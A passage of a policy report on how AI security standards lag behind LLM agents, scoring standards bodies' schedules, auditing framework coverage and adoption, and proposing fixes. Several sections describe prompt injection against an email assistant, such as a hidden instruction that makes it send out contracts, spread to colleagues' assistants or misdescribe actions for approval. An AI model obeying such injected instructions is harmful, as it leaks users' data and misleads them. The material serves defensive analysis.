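The delay therefore deprived providers of the standards' advice and helped to postpone the legal duties. Even with the postponement, publication in August 2027 would leave providers less than four months to adapt before the first duties apply.

Since August 2025, a separate duty in the AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to give those models and their physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity protection. The Commission relied on a code of practice instead of waiting for a harmonised standard. Independent experts wrote the code in about nine months and finished it ten weeks after the law's deadline of 2 May 2025.

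### ISO/IEC 27090

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are writing ISO/IEC 27090, which covers security threats to AI systems. It belongs to the same family as ISO/IEC 27001, the standard many companies use to certify their information security management. ISO/IEC 27090 became a draft international standard in 2025, the stage at which national bodies vote and comment on a nearly complete text.

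The document offers guidance rather than requirements, so auditors won't be able to certify companies against it as they can with ISO/IEC 27001. It will therefore be less useful than a certifiable standard to a buyer who wants a supplier to prove that its email assistant is secure.

### Scoring the schedules

A published schedule is a forecast, and it is easier to check than most forecasts of attacks because it specifies a document and a date. The clearest example of a schedule being met is SP 800-218A, NIST's practices for developing generative AI securely. An executive order of October 2023 gave NIST 270 days to produce it, and NIST published the final text on the 270th day.

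| Body and promise | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NIST: final SP 800-218A | July 2024 | On time |
| CEN-CENELEC: AI Act standards | 30 April 2025 | Missed; the cybersecurity draft reached public enquiry in May 2026 |
| EU: code of practice for general-purpose models | 2 May 2025 | Ten weeks late |
| CEN-CENELEC: enquiry on prEN 18286 | 10 September 2025 | 50 days late |
| NIST: first overlay draft | Late 2025 | Missed; only an outline in January 2026 |
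| NIST: public workshop on the overlays | 31 December 2025 | Two weeks late |
| NIST: drafts of the first two overlay volumes | 30 June 2026 | Missed; neither listed on 20 October |
| EU: first high-risk duties | 2 August 2026 | Moved to 2 December 2027 |
| NIST: initial public draft of the Cyber AI Profile | End of 2026 | Open |
| CEN-CENELEC: publication of prEN 18286 | 31 January 2027 | Open |
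| NIST: all overlays final | End of 2027 | Open |

The bodies have kept one of the eight promises that have fallen due. This count somewhat overstates the problem because the misses are not independent. NIST missed two successive dates for largely the same overlay draft, and the EU postponed its duties partly because CEN-CENELEC was late. A workshop held two weeks into January is also a trivial miss compared with a standard more than a year overdue.

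The table leaves out bodies that didn't publish deadlines, including OWASP and ETSI, which both finished their documents quickly. If they had announced deadlines and met them, the record would look better.

SP 800-218A was also easier to produce than the others, because NIST was extending an existing document on secure software development and didn't need a vote to approve the result. NIST published it on time, which shows that a public body can issue guidance on generative AI within nine months, but a harmonised standard involves national delegations, industry and the European Commission.

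### The lag for agents

The wait for a standard on agents can be calculated as

lag = date of the document − date when agents came into wide use

There is no official date for when agents came into wide use. July 2025 is a reasonable choice because more than a million developers had installed the Amazon Q extension alone by then, according to Koi. Some of them may never have used its agent, but a product with that many installs is no longer niche. Another possible starting point is November 2024, when Anthropic released MCP and made it much easier to connect models to tools.

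The end point should be the final version of a document written for agents by a recognised body, with controls an assessor can check. NIST's agent overlay is the closest match among the documents here. If NIST finalises it in December 2027, at the end of the planned period, the lag from July 2025 will be 29 months.

That assumes no further delay. By 20 October 2026, the first drafts were 112 days late. If NIST shifts the rest of the schedule by the same amount, the agent volume will be final in April 2028. The delay could instead grow in proportion to the length of the work. NIST planned to publish the first drafts 173 days after the January outline, but 285 days had passed without them, 65% longer than planned. If the whole series overran by 65%, it would end in April 2029. Both projections are based on a single delay, so they give only a rough range.

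Other choices of document give very different answers.

| Document counted | Date | Months from July 2025 | Months from November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP's first LLM list, which includes excessive agency | August 2023 | −23 | −15 |
| OWASP's agent list | December 2025 | 5 | 13 |
| ETSI's EN 304 223, on AI in general | January 2026 | 6 | 14 |
| NIST's principles for agent identity | October 2026 | 15 | 23 |
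| NIST's taxonomy with a focus on agents | March 2027, if comments take as long as before | 20 | 28 |
| CEN-CENELEC's prEN 18282, for high-risk systems | August 2027, if it keeps pace with prEN 18286 | 25 | 33 |
| NIST's agent overlay, on schedule | December 2027 | 29 | 37 |
| NIST's agent overlay, delayed | April 2028 to April 2029 | 33 to 45 | 41 to 53 |

A negative number means the guidance came before agents were in wide use. Changing the start date shifts every result by eight months, while changing the document can shift it by more than four years. A claim that standards lag behind agents "by two years" is therefore not very informative unless it specifies the document.

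The order of the rows reflects how much each document has to specify. A list of risks can come out within months because its authors only have to agree on what could go wrong. A control overlay also has to specify what to do about each risk, and a harmonised standard has to do so in terms that a regulator will accept as evidence of compliance with a law. If agents change substantially every year, a document that takes 29 months to appear will describe agents at least two generations old, unless its authors keep revising the draft.

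### The case that standards are keeping pace

One argument against the idea of a lag is that organisations have had suitable controls all along. NIST describes its general framework for managing security risk as technology-neutral, so that organisations can apply it to any information system without modification. The overlay outline gives the argument some support, because NIST mostly plans to add explanation to the 11 sample controls. It also proposes a specific setting for one of them, vulnerability scanning, but marks no change to the basic requirement of any.

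This fits both the documented attacks and the vulnerability records, which contain familiar programming mistakes. Even without a standard for LLMs, a company could know that it should keep keys off public websites and give a build system's token narrow permissions. The standards relevant to such failures had existed for decades, but companies had trouble applying them.

The argument is weaker for prompt injection. One control that NIST is considering for predictive AI restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. This makes sense for a model that reads factory sensors, but an email assistant has to read messages from strangers. Applying the control literally would stop the attack but make the assistant useless. Somebody still has to work out what the assistant may safely do with untrusted text, which the general catalogue wasn't written to address. NIST's request for information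 treats the risks from the model inside an agent as novel.

Community guidance also came early by historical standards. Willison named prompt injection in September 2022. OWASP's list of LLM risks ranked it first 11 months later, and NIST's taxonomy covered it 16 months after the naming. A hacker magazine described SQL injection in 1998, five years before OWASP published its first list of web risks in 2003. OWASP didn't exist until 2001, so part of the difference is that the organisations needed to respond were already in place when LLMs arrived.

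A company can also use the preliminary Cyber AI Profile or the new taxonomy before NIST finishes them, and engineers don't need to wait for the overlay to restrict an agent's permissions. Taking longer may also improve the final standards. A detailed standard for agents published in early 2025 would have preceded most of the attacks that researchers demonstrated that year, and might have based its requirements on products that have since changed.

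Companies have had guidance, but it is less useful to a buyer who wants to put a requirement in a contract or a regulator who wants to enforce one. The advice to give an agent only the access it needs has been available since at least 2023, but a supplier and a customer can interpret it very differently. The supplier might think that an assistant needs the whole mailbox to answer questions well, while the customer expects it to open one folder. A final control for agents could require them to agree on a limit that an assessor can test.

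## Whether organisations follow standards and whether standards reduce attacks

A standard that sets a testable limit on an agent's permissions protects a company only if it covers the right threats, the company follows it, and the limit works in practice. Researchers have audited which threats AI frameworks cover, and governments and vendors have surveyed adoption. LLM standards are too new to provide much evidence of their effect, so the longer histories of web security, Britain's certification scheme and the payment-card rules are more useful for judging whether standards work.

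### How auditors score gaps in coverage

Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, report that NIST's AI Risk Management Framework leaves 69.23% of identified risks unaddressed. The framework, released in January 2023, is voluntary guidance on AI risks in general. The percentage is not the share of known attacks that the framework fails to address.

Five researchers at the University of Guelph read the framework line by line, along with a data-protection toolkit from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and ALTAI, an EU self-assessment list for trustworthy AI. They noted every passage that could weaken security if an organisation followed it as written, such as NIST's use of "acceptable limits" without a definition. They found 136 of these concerns, rated each for probability and severity, and calculated

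gap = concerns rated high or extremely high risk ÷ all concerns × 100

The concerns in this formula are all faults that the researchers found in the document, and "unaddressed" means that they considered the fault serious. The formula leaves out threats that the document handles well. A document with just two faults, both serious, would have a gap of 100% and look worse than NIST's framework, which has 54 serious faults out of 78. Adding 20 trivial faults to NIST's framework would lower its gap from 69% to 55%.

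The published percentages also don't match the paper's own counts of concerns at each risk level.

| Document | Concerns | Published gap | Gap calculated from the counts by risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | 78 | 69.23% | 62.8% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 75.00% | 60.7% |
| ICO toolkit | 30 | 80.00% | 63.3% |

On the recalculated figures the three documents are nearly level, and ALTAI replaces NIST as the best.

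The researchers agreed closely about what counted as a concern, and four outside experts checked a selection. Madhavan and colleagues acknowledge that the ICO toolkit and ALTAI had other purposes, but say they audited both because organisations use them as security guidance. The study is decent evidence that these documents are too vague for that use, but it doesn't show what share of attacks they miss.

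*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) comes closer to measuring coverage because it starts from a list of threats. It scores 16 frameworks from 1 to 3 on each of 193 threats to multi-agent systems. OWASP's work on agents came first with 65.3%, although it covered only 14.5% of the threats directly. The frameworks were weakest on unpredictable agent behaviour, averaging 1.23.

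The 65.3% appears to be the average score divided by the maximum of 3. If so, OWASP's average was about 1.96, and a framework that covered nothing would still get 33%. On a scale that started at zero, OWASP's coverage would be 48%.

The result depends even more on how Nguyen and colleagues made the list. They had a generative AI model produce about 1,700 candidate threats from a long technical description of agent systems, and a certified specialist reviewed them. The prompts required the model to explain how each threat differed from those already covered in NIST publications, including NIST's taxonomy of attacks and its AI Risk Management Framework. They then scored NIST's framework against a list designed to leave out what NIST had covered, which made a low score more likely.

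The list also gives every entry the same weight. Six entries describe ways a user interface can hide what agents are doing, for example an approval screen that shows "Update customer record" when the agent will change a production database. A framework that requires interfaces to show every action might score higher on all six, while one that prevents a single, far more damaging attack would score higher on only one.

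Other audits use different lists and reach a similar ranking. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to systems that use MCP, finds that OWASP's two lists cover these threats partially and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework does not cover them. Even OWASP's agent list has no precise category for a tool that changes its behaviour after the user trusts it. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) finds that every binding framework it compares was completed before or while agents emerged. Only documents from 2025 or later, mostly written specifically for agents, cover agents directly.

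The audits' agreement on how the documents rank is more convincing than any of their percentages. General frameworks cover little about agents. Documents written for agents cover more, but most lack legal force. All these audits compare texts, however, and a general control can reduce the damage from a threat it doesn't name, as least privilege would if an email assistant were hit by prompt injection. A control can also fail to stop a threat it does name. For example, in December 2024 attackers compromised Ultralytics, a widely used AI library, by inserting malicious code after review but before publication, and organisations that carefully scanned their software components still installed it (The Hacker News, 2025).

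### How many organisations follow the guidance

The best survey of uptake is the British government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT and Home Office, 2026), for which the research company Ipsos questioned a random sample of 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025. About 31% were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it. Of these, 24% had security practices or processes to manage the risks, 38% planned to introduce some within a year, and 31% had no such plans.

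The 24% somewhat understates how many AI users have practices in place, because the group includes companies that were only considering AI. About 7% of all businesses had such practices and 21% had already adopted some AI tools, so at most about 35% of adopters had them. The question covered AI in general and any kind of practice, so a company could answer yes because it had told staff not to paste customer data into a chatbot.

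Vendors' surveys ask about other things and usually about larger companies.

| Sponsor | Respondents | What they were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| British government | Businesses using, adopting or considering AI | Security practices for AI risks | 24% had them |
| Cisco, which sells security products | Organisations, most of which planned to deploy agents | Whether they were prepared to secure those agents | 29% were |
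| World Economic Forum, with Accenture | 804 executives and security specialists in 92 countries | A process for checking AI tools before deployment | 64% had one |
| Sygnia, an incident-response company | 600 senior IT and security leaders | Readiness for a major cyberattack tomorrow | 73% were not fully ready |

People often quote Cisco's figure of 29% for companies' preparedness to secure AI agents. Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments* reports it from Cisco's *State of AI Security 2026*, without the sample or the wording of the question. It may come from the AI Readiness Index 2025, for which Cisco surveyed 8,000 senior IT and business leaders at organisations with more than 500 employees. Either way, the figure measures confidence, because respondents judged their own preparedness and nobody checked their answers against the companies' actual controls.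 A manager who knows little about prompt injection may feel more prepared than a specialist who has watched an agent leak files, so better-informed companies could give gloomier answers.

*How to Secure Enterprise AI* (The Hacker News, 2026), which promotes a guide by Sygnia, cites the company's 73% figure, but that figure isn't about AI. The article also cites another source's figure that 38% of organisations have a comprehensive AI policy.

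Organisation size probably explains much of the difference between 24% in Britain and 64% in the World Economic Forum's survey. More than half of the businesses in the British sample had fewer than ten employees, and many had nobody in an IT role. None of the four results measures how many organisations follow a particular AI security standard.

Cyber Essentials, the British government's general certification scheme, gives a better idea of how standards spread. It requires basic controls in five areas: firewalls, secure settings, user access, malware protection, and software updates. In the same survey, 5% of businesses said they adhered to it, up from 3% a year earlier, and 2% said they adhered to Cyber Essentials Plus, which adds outside testing of the controls. But 24% reported having controls in all five areas. If their answers are right, counting certificates would miss most of the companies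 that have the controls the standard requires. However, 18% of respondents didn't know whether their company held Cyber Essentials or the ISO 27001 certificate, although they were the ones most responsible for its security.

Government guidance on cyber security has led only a minority of businesses to make changes. When prompted, 58% of businesses remembered at least one government communication or guide on the subject. Of those, 38% (roughly 22% of all businesses) had changed something as a result, and 46% had done nothing.

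Pressure from customers seems to work better. The share of large businesses that required suppliers to hold Cyber Essentials rose from 10% to 26% in a year, and the share of small businesses that held it rose from 5% to 12%. The survey doesn't prove that one caused the other, and only 155 large businesses took part. But one small company told the interviewers it was looking into certification "purely because clients are asking for it", and a charity said insurance would be prohibitively expensive without certification.

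AI frameworks offer fewer such rewards. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that current frameworks don't produce a signal that buyers can recognise, which leaves companies little reason to do more than the minimum. Legal protection could be another reward. Colorado's original AI law let a company defend itself in court by showing that it had followed NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or the ISO standard on AI management. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026.

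### What reduced SQL injection

SQL injection is a useful test because it has a history of almost 30 years and a known fix. The fix is to use prepared statements, which send the command and the data separately. Java's standard database interface has included them since 1997, a year before the first published description of SQL injection.

OWASP ranked injection flaws sixth in its first list of web risks in 2003, second in 2007 and first in 2010. OWASP's list was guidance, but from December 2004 the payment-card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, required companies that handle card data to develop web applications according to secure-coding guidelines, which covered injection. From mid-2008, companies also had to get the code of their public web applications reviewed or put a special firewall in front of them. According to the NCSC, attacks still kept increasing until around 2010.

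During the same years, programmers' tools were also changing. Django, a web framework released in 2005, automatically separates commands from data when programmers use its standard query methods. At the end of 2015, PHP, the language behind much of the web, dropped its old MySQL interface, which did not support prepared statements.

A default like Django's matters because people forget. Suppose a programmer who knows the safe method remembers to use it 99% of the time. In an application with 200 database queries, the chance that all of them are safe is 0.99^200, or about 13%. With a safe default, the programmer has to override it to write an unsafe query, and even a programmer who has never read a security standard is protected.

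Safer tools therefore probably caused most of the fall in SQL injection. The dates fit this explanation but can't prove it, because the card rules were in force over the same period and may have pushed companies towards the new tools. A better test would compare applications that handled card data with similar ones that didn't. If the rules were the main cause, SQL injection should have fallen earlier and further in the applications that handled card data. If the tools were the main cause, it should have fallen in new applications of both kinds and persisted in old ones.

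Evidence on how far SQL injection has declined is also mixed. In OWASP's list, injection dropped from first in 2017 to third in 2021 and fifth in 2025, even though OWASP had widened the category to include another common web attack. But in MITRE's ranking of dangerous software weaknesses, SQL injection was first in 2011, sixth in 2019 and second in 2025. MITRE's recent rankings are based on the number and severity of published vulnerability records, while OWASP relies largely on tests of applications. Both show only how weaknesses compare with one another. SQL injection has a complete technical fix, but in 2023, 25 years after it was first described, criminals used one such flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer product, to steal data from more than 2,000 organisations.

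Prompt injection has no equivalent of the prepared statement, so a standard can't require one and an auditor can't check for it. The lesson about defaults applies better. If the common tools for building agents blocked outside email and payments until a developer switched them on, even developers who ignored every standard would produce less dangerous agents. Unlike defaults that prevent SQL injection, these would only limit the harm, because the attack would still sometimes work on the model.

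### What Cyber Essentials shows

The British government says organisations with the Cyber Essentials controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. If certification alone caused that difference, it would be one of the most effective security measures available.

However, careful companies are more likely to certify, and they would have made fewer claims anyway. Suppose that careful companies without a certificate make 20 claims per 1,000 policies and careless ones make 125. Only careful companies certify, and certification halves their claims to 10. If nearly all uncertified companies are careless, certified companies make 92% fewer claims than the rest, although certification reduced their claims by only 50%. Smaller organisations that certify fully can also get a basic insurance policy with the certificate. Some of them might not have bought cover otherwise and might not think to claim on it,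 which would lower the claim rate without preventing any attacks.

A naive comparison can just as easily make the scheme look harmful. In the survey by DSIT and the Home Office, large businesses were far more likely than average to hold Cyber Essentials, and 69% of them reported a breach or attack in the past year, compared with 42% of businesses with fewer than ten employees. Large businesses report more attacks because they have more to steal and more staff watching for attacks, not because they hold certificates. A fair comparison would match companies by size, industry and earlier security habits, or follow the same companies before and after they certified.

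Researchers at Lancaster University avoided the selection problem by assessing the controls themselves. They examined 200 known vulnerabilities and judged that the five controls would wholly or partly protect small companies' networks against nearly all of them. They relied on expert judgement instead of observing attacks, and assumed that companies applied the controls properly. Their findings still give a reason to think that the controls account for some of the 92%.

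Much of that benefit should carry over to the ordinary software around an LLM. Installing updates promptly would fix the command-injection flaws that are common in vulnerability databases, and strict access controls would limit what an attacker could reach with a stolen password. But an email with a hidden instruction for an LLM assistant arrives through a channel that the firewall has to leave open, contains no malware, and can work on fully updated software. Of the five controls, only limits on access would do much against such an email, and only if the company applied them to the assistant as well as to its employees.

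### What the payment-card rules show

PCI DSS is a stricter test of compliance because the card networks make it a condition of handling cards and can penalise companies that fall short. Even so, Verizon, which has sold compliance assessments, found that only 27.9% of the organisations it examined fully complied in 2019, down from 55.4% in 2016. These were interim checks, so many of the organisations that did not fully comply may have passed their formal assessment.

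Verizon has also said that its investigators had never found a breached company fully compliant at the time of the breach. If 28% of companies comply and compliance has no effect, the chance of finding none among ten randomly chosen victims is about 4%, so this could be strong evidence that compliance helps. But investigators judge compliance after they know that attackers got in, and they look much harder than a routine assessor does. They may treat the hole the attackers used as proof that the company didn't comply, and if they always do, no breach could count against the standard.

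The breach at Heartland Payment Systems, an American card processor, shows why it is hard to tell whether compliance prevents attacks. An assessor found Heartland compliant in April 2008, but criminals who had got in through SQL injection stole data from more than 100 million cards. Visa later removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies, too late to help any customer who had relied on the assessment, and maintained that no breached company had been compliant at the time of its breach. The assessor and Visa could both have judged honestly, since the assessor may have examined only part of a large network, or the network may have changed afterwards.

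Certificates for general security have the same weakness. In 2020, attackers got into many American government agencies through SolarWinds software updates. Throughout the compromise, SolarWinds held ISO 27001 certification and a SOC 2 report, which is an auditor's opinion on a service company's controls. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that ISO 27001 certification is evidence of a management system rather than of security.

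Agents may make such certificates go out of date faster. An assessor could test an email assistant in March and find that it can't send mail outside the company. If the provider replaced the model in April and an employee connected a tool in May that can send messages anywhere, the certificate would still describe the assistant as it was in March.

Under the card industry's approach, a shop that never stores card numbers has fewer requirements to meet, and a thief who gets past its defences finds no stored numbers to take. A company can similarly deny its assistant access to confidential contracts. This works less well than it does for a shop, which can still take payments without storing card numbers, because the assistant can't answer questions about contracts it can't read.

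## What standards bodies would need to do

Standards for LLMs have tended to arrive late and cover agents poorly, and systems certified under them often change afterwards. Six proposals address these problems, and some standards bodies have begun to act on parts of them.

| Proposal | Failure it answers | Who could act |
|---|---|---|
| A stable core with annexes on threats | Texts go out of date while committees revise them | ETSI, CEN-CENELEC, ISO/IEC |
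| Early drafts and faster approval | Final texts arrive long after the products | NIST and the formal standards bodies |
| Limits on what a deceived model can do | No known method stops every injection | Standards bodies and makers of agent software |
| Repeated tests by adaptive attackers | Fixed tests miss new attacks, and systems change after certification | Assessors and developers |
| An LLM field in vulnerability records, and incident rates | Raw counts can't show whether systems are becoming less safe | The CVE Program, GitHub and national agencies |
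| Money for staff, participants and auditors | Deadlines slip, and few people can check an agent | Governments and large buyers |

### A stable core with annexes that change

A standards body could split a standard into a short core and an annex. The core would contain requirements that should stay valid for years, such as giving an agent only the access its task needs. The annex would describe current attacks, and a small group of experts would revise it every few months.

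EN 304 223, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), partly works this way. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) describes a separate guide that applies the standard's general principles to particular cases, including a company's customer chatbot and a law firm's research assistant. ETSI can revise the guide without putting the standard to another vote.

CEN-CENELEC's draft standard for the AI Act, prEN 18282, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), instead has separate main clauses on data poisoning, model poisoning and other named attacks. Data poisoning gets about two pages, while all threats specific to generative AI, including LLMs, share a clause of about a page at most. An annex gives examples of threats, but CEN-CENELEC would have to amend the standard itself to expand the clause that covers LLMs.

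Standards bodies can already keep a core up to date by citing other documents without a date, because the latest edition then applies. If a reference is dated, only that edition applies. With an undated reference, a core could require providers to assess every threat in the latest edition of a list such as NIST's taxonomy and record what they did about each. Neither the ETSI standard nor the CEN-CENELEC draft contains a binding reference, dated or undated.

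The main objection is that whoever edits the list could then change companies' duties without a vote. This would be especially awkward for a harmonised standard, because the European Commission assesses a fixed text before giving it legal effect. The standards body could reduce the problem by requiring companies only to consider each new threat, giving them a few months to do so, and letting them choose the safeguard. It would be easier to start with voluntary standards.

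Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme is an encouraging precedent for splitting a standard into a fixed part and a part that changes. It has kept the same five controls since 2014 while revising the detailed requirements several times, for example to bring cloud services into scope in 2022. NIST's control overlays work on the same principle, but their drafts are still late, so the split doesn't help unless somebody has time to write the changing part.

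### Earlier drafts and faster approval

NIST's "zero drafts" pilot is meant to give standards committees a draft to start from. NIST chooses a topic, publishes an outline, collects comments and writes a draft that is as complete as possible. It then submits the draft to a standards body, which can still change it. The process lets people comment even if they can't attend years of committee meetings.

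The first full draft appeared in July 2026, about 16 months after NIST created the project's web page, and covers public documentation of models and datasets. The second topic, testing, has only reached the outline stage, and neither topic is attacks on agents. NIST hasn't yet submitted a draft to a standards body. *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, a presentation by Dunietz, the head of NIST's AI standards group, treats the project's effect on speed as an open question.

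Fast approval routes have a longer record. The clocks in the table start at different stages, so the times are only roughly comparable.

| Route | Document | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC fast track | Office Open XML | Submitted December 2006 | Approved April 2008 | 16 months |
| ISO/IEC route for published specifications | SPDX | Vote opened December 2020 | Published August 2021 | 8.5 months |
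| ETSI approval procedure | EN 304 223 | September 2025 | Adopted December 2025 | 3 months |
| CEN-CENELEC, with exceptional measures | EN 18286 | Enquiry opened October 2025 | Adopted July 2026 | 8.5 months |

The fast track lets a standard that industry has already written enter the international process as a finished draft (ISO, 2008). Microsoft's Office Open XML, the format of modern Word and Excel files, took this route and caused a long dispute. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed against the approval, but too few other members supported them, according to NISO's *ISO/IEC reject the appeals against OOXML* (2008). South Africa complained in a letter, quoted in *South Africa Appeals OOXML Adoption*, that the process had "harmed the reputations of both ISO and IEC". The responsible committee later changed its procedures, which Linux Today's *Lessons learned from a hasty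 standard* interprets as a response to the criticism.

SPDX, a format for listing software components, went through more smoothly. TFiR's *SPDX 2.2 Is The Second ISO/IEC JTC 1 Submission From JDF* explains that the Linux Foundation submitted it under a similar procedure. The vote on ISO/IEC's *SPDX Specification V2.2.1* (2020) lasted 12 weeks, and ISO/IEC (2021) published the standard less than six months later. Office Open XML had a rival format with committed supporters, so the difference may be due more to the level of disagreement than to the procedure.

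The European measures have produced one early success. CEN-CENELEC's quality-management standard for the AI Act was listed for publication in January 2027, but CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July 2026. The Commission's decision gave it legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. If the cybersecurity standard moves as quickly after its enquiry begins, CEN-CENELEC will adopt it in late January 2027, and it will take legal effect around the end of April. The August 2027 estimate, which relied on the old listing, now looks too late. The April date would give providers about seven months to prepare for the first high-risk duties, instead of less than four.

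This speed had two drawbacks. *Speed vs Safety* (2025), from the law firm CMS, reports that several committee members thought a small drafting group and fewer stages could undermine consensus. *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), from the European Trade Union Confederation, reports that in September 2025 CEN and CENELEC postponed all new AI proposals outside the Commission's request until the requested standards had been through their enquiries. This would have delayed any proposal for a general standard on agents.

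CEN-CENELEC replies that every member and stakeholder can still comment during the enquiry, and that the committee will start on the next version immediately after publication. It called the measures temporary, but similar measures are becoming normal. Under CEN's *Improving the EN Development Process*, a draft that passes its enquiry goes to publication unless the committee responds within six weeks. A fast route is therefore easier to defend for a text that people have already used and criticised, such as ETSI's standard, than for new requirements that companies still dispute.

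### Limits on what a deceived model can do

A requirement to limit the damage from a prompt injection stays useful longer than one to block known attack wordings, because it doesn't depend on how the attacker fooled the model. OWASP's 2026 list already recommends this approach. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the list's advice includes restricting an agent's tools and what the model's outputs can reach.

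ETSI requires least privilege and a risk assessment of the permissions an AI system receives. But it only recommends that developers and operators build in the means for human oversight, so a company could meet every requirement and still let an agent send documents to strangers without human approval.

For the email assistant, a stricter standard might lead to the following changes.

| Permission | Before | After | What a successful injection could still do |
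|---|---|---|---|
| Reading mail | Every employee's mailbox | The inbox of the employee who asked | Distort the summary or leave something out |
| Reading files | All shared documents | Files the employee selects for the task | Misreport or quote from those files |
| Sending mail | Anyone, without approval | Plain text to colleagues; approval for attachments and outside addresses | Mislead colleagues, or pass the injection to their assistants |
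| Outside links and images | Load automatically | Blocked | Nothing by this route |
| Deleting mail | Allowed | Not allowed | Nothing by this route |
| Long-term memory | The model can change it | Only the employee can change it | Nothing after the task ends |
| Access credential | Permanent, shared by all staff | Separate for each task, expires in minutes | Use the remaining permissions until it expires |

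Before the changes, one malicious email could make the assistant collect contracts from across the company and send them to an outside address. Afterwards, the same email could still make the assistant omit a deadline from a summary, which might be expensive. It could also spread between colleagues' assistants, as in the Morris II demonstration. But the attacker could steal a contract only if an employee had selected it for the task and then approved sending it out.

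An assessor could test these limits by replacing the LLM with a simple program that always obeys the attacker, which requires no knowledge of current attacks. If that program can't send a contract outside the company without approval, a deceived LLM can't do so through the same software either. The result stays valid if the provider changes the model, but not if somebody adds a tool.

Approval only works if people read what they approve. Suppose 20 prompt injections a year get the model to try to send a contract outside the company. An employee who has to review 50 messages a day might approve ten of the 20, while one who reviews only five a day might approve two. Ordinary software should generate the approval screen from the real recipient and attachment, because an injection could also make the model describe the action falsely.

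European payment rules are a useful precedent. Since 2019, they have required customers to confirm many online payments through a second check tied to the exact amount and recipient. Regulators later found lower fraud rates on card payments confirmed this way. But fraudsters adapted by persuading people to approve fraudulent payments themselves, and attackers would probably try the same with users of agents.

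The strongest objection to limiting an agent to the access it needs is that suppliers and customers can disagree about what it needs, and a strict reading will make some products much less useful. A better rule might list the actions that always require approval, such as moving data outside the organisation, making payments, deleting records and changing permissions. Companies could then give an agent wide access to information where the task justified it, while still requiring approval for actions that could cause a loss if the agent made a mistake.

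### Tests by attackers who adapt

Assistants need testing even when the damage they can do is limited, because one that misreports deadlines is still a poor assistant. A checklist can confirm that a company has installed an injection filter, but not whether the filter works against an attacker who studies it. Such study made a large difference in CAISI's tests.

ETSI requires security tests before release, but only recommends using independent testers and retesting after major updates. The contents of the CEN-CENELEC draft are more promising, with clauses on when to repeat tests, how much the attacker should know, red-team testing (simulated attacks by people) and acceptance criteria.

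A pass mark has to specify how many scenarios the testers try and how long they may keep trying. If they choose scenarios at random and the agent must withstand attacks in all of them, the number needed to show with 95% confidence that attackers can break fewer than 1% is the smallest n for which

0.99^n ≤ 0.05

This gives 299 scenarios. A good agent, one that attackers could break in only 0.5% of scenarios, would still fail the test 78% of the time, so suppliers would press for an easier one.

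If passing a test meant withstanding attacks in all 100 scenarios, an agent that attackers could break in 2% of cases would pass 13% of the time. If its supplier could take the test five times, with new scenarios each time, and publish only the best result, the chance of passing would rise to 51%. A supplier could also hire weak attackers, train the agent on published scenarios or make it refuse nearly every request. To prevent this, an assessor would have to register each test in advance, choose the attackers, keep some scenarios secret and measure how much useful work the agent still does. The pass mark should also be stricter for attacks that steal money than for those that spoil a summary.

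Banks have undergone tests of this kind since 2014 under the Bank of England's CBEST scheme, in which specialists imitate real attackers against a bank's live systems. The scheme has no pass mark and ends with a plan to fix what the testers found, so banks have less reason to game the result. The published findings describe familiar weaknesses year after year, and they don't show how many attacks the scheme has prevented.

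Such testing is expensive, and two good teams may reach different results. Automated benchmarks are cheaper, and organisations with little time or money increasingly use them when buying AI, but NIST warns that they don't suit every evaluation, according to ExecutiveGov. A sensible compromise would be to use automated tests for assistants that only summarise and human attackers for agents that can spend money, run code or send out confidential data.

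### Records that can show a trend

Better vulnerability records would show standards bodies which requirements to change first, though they wouldn't stop an attack. Shifat and colleagues had to sort packages by hand because GitHub's advisories have no field for LLM involvement. GitHub and the CVE Program could add one with four values: no LLM involved, an ordinary flaw in LLM software, a flaw that attackers reach through a model's output, and unknown. For example, a command-injection flaw in an email-assistant library would keep its CWE label, and the new field would show whether a hidden instruction could trigger it.

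People can apply labels like these fairly consistently. When two of the researchers independently assigned OWASP's risks to 100 advisories, their agreement was 0.95 on one standard measure and 0.76 on a stricter one, where 1 is perfect. Getting issuers to fill in the field is the difficult part. CWE labels have existed for years, but only 11% of the AI-related records in Trend Micro's data had one. Making the new field compulsory and allowing "unknown" would at least show how much was missing.

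Incident reports need a denominator, such as the number of requests:

incident rate = incidents ÷ requests handled

If companies reported 40 incidents in a billion requests one year and 60 in three billion the next, the number of incidents would rise by half while the rate fell from 40 to 20 per billion. Requests differ in risk, so companies should report separate figures for agents that can send data or make payments and for chatbots that only answer questions.

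The voluntary reports that the October practices invite will reveal little about attacks on LLMs, because the agencies' definition of a control incident leaves out prompt injection, according to National Law Review. In aviation, NASA has collected voluntary, confidential reports from pilots and others since 1976. These have revealed many hazards, but NASA warns that they can't show how common a problem is. Accident rates come instead from compulsory reports and counts of flights.

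Companies may object that the number of requests is a trade secret. An agency could collect the figures privately and publish only totals for the whole industry, as statistical offices do with sales.

### Who will do the work

All of these proposals need people with scarce skills. In a presentation published by the Council of the EU, CEN-CENELEC said that many of the experts who had joined its AI committee were new to drafting standards. The dates for NIST's overlays depend on available resources. Governments could fund permanent editors to maintain the threat annexes, and could pay for the time of independent researchers and small firms, who otherwise take part at their own expense.

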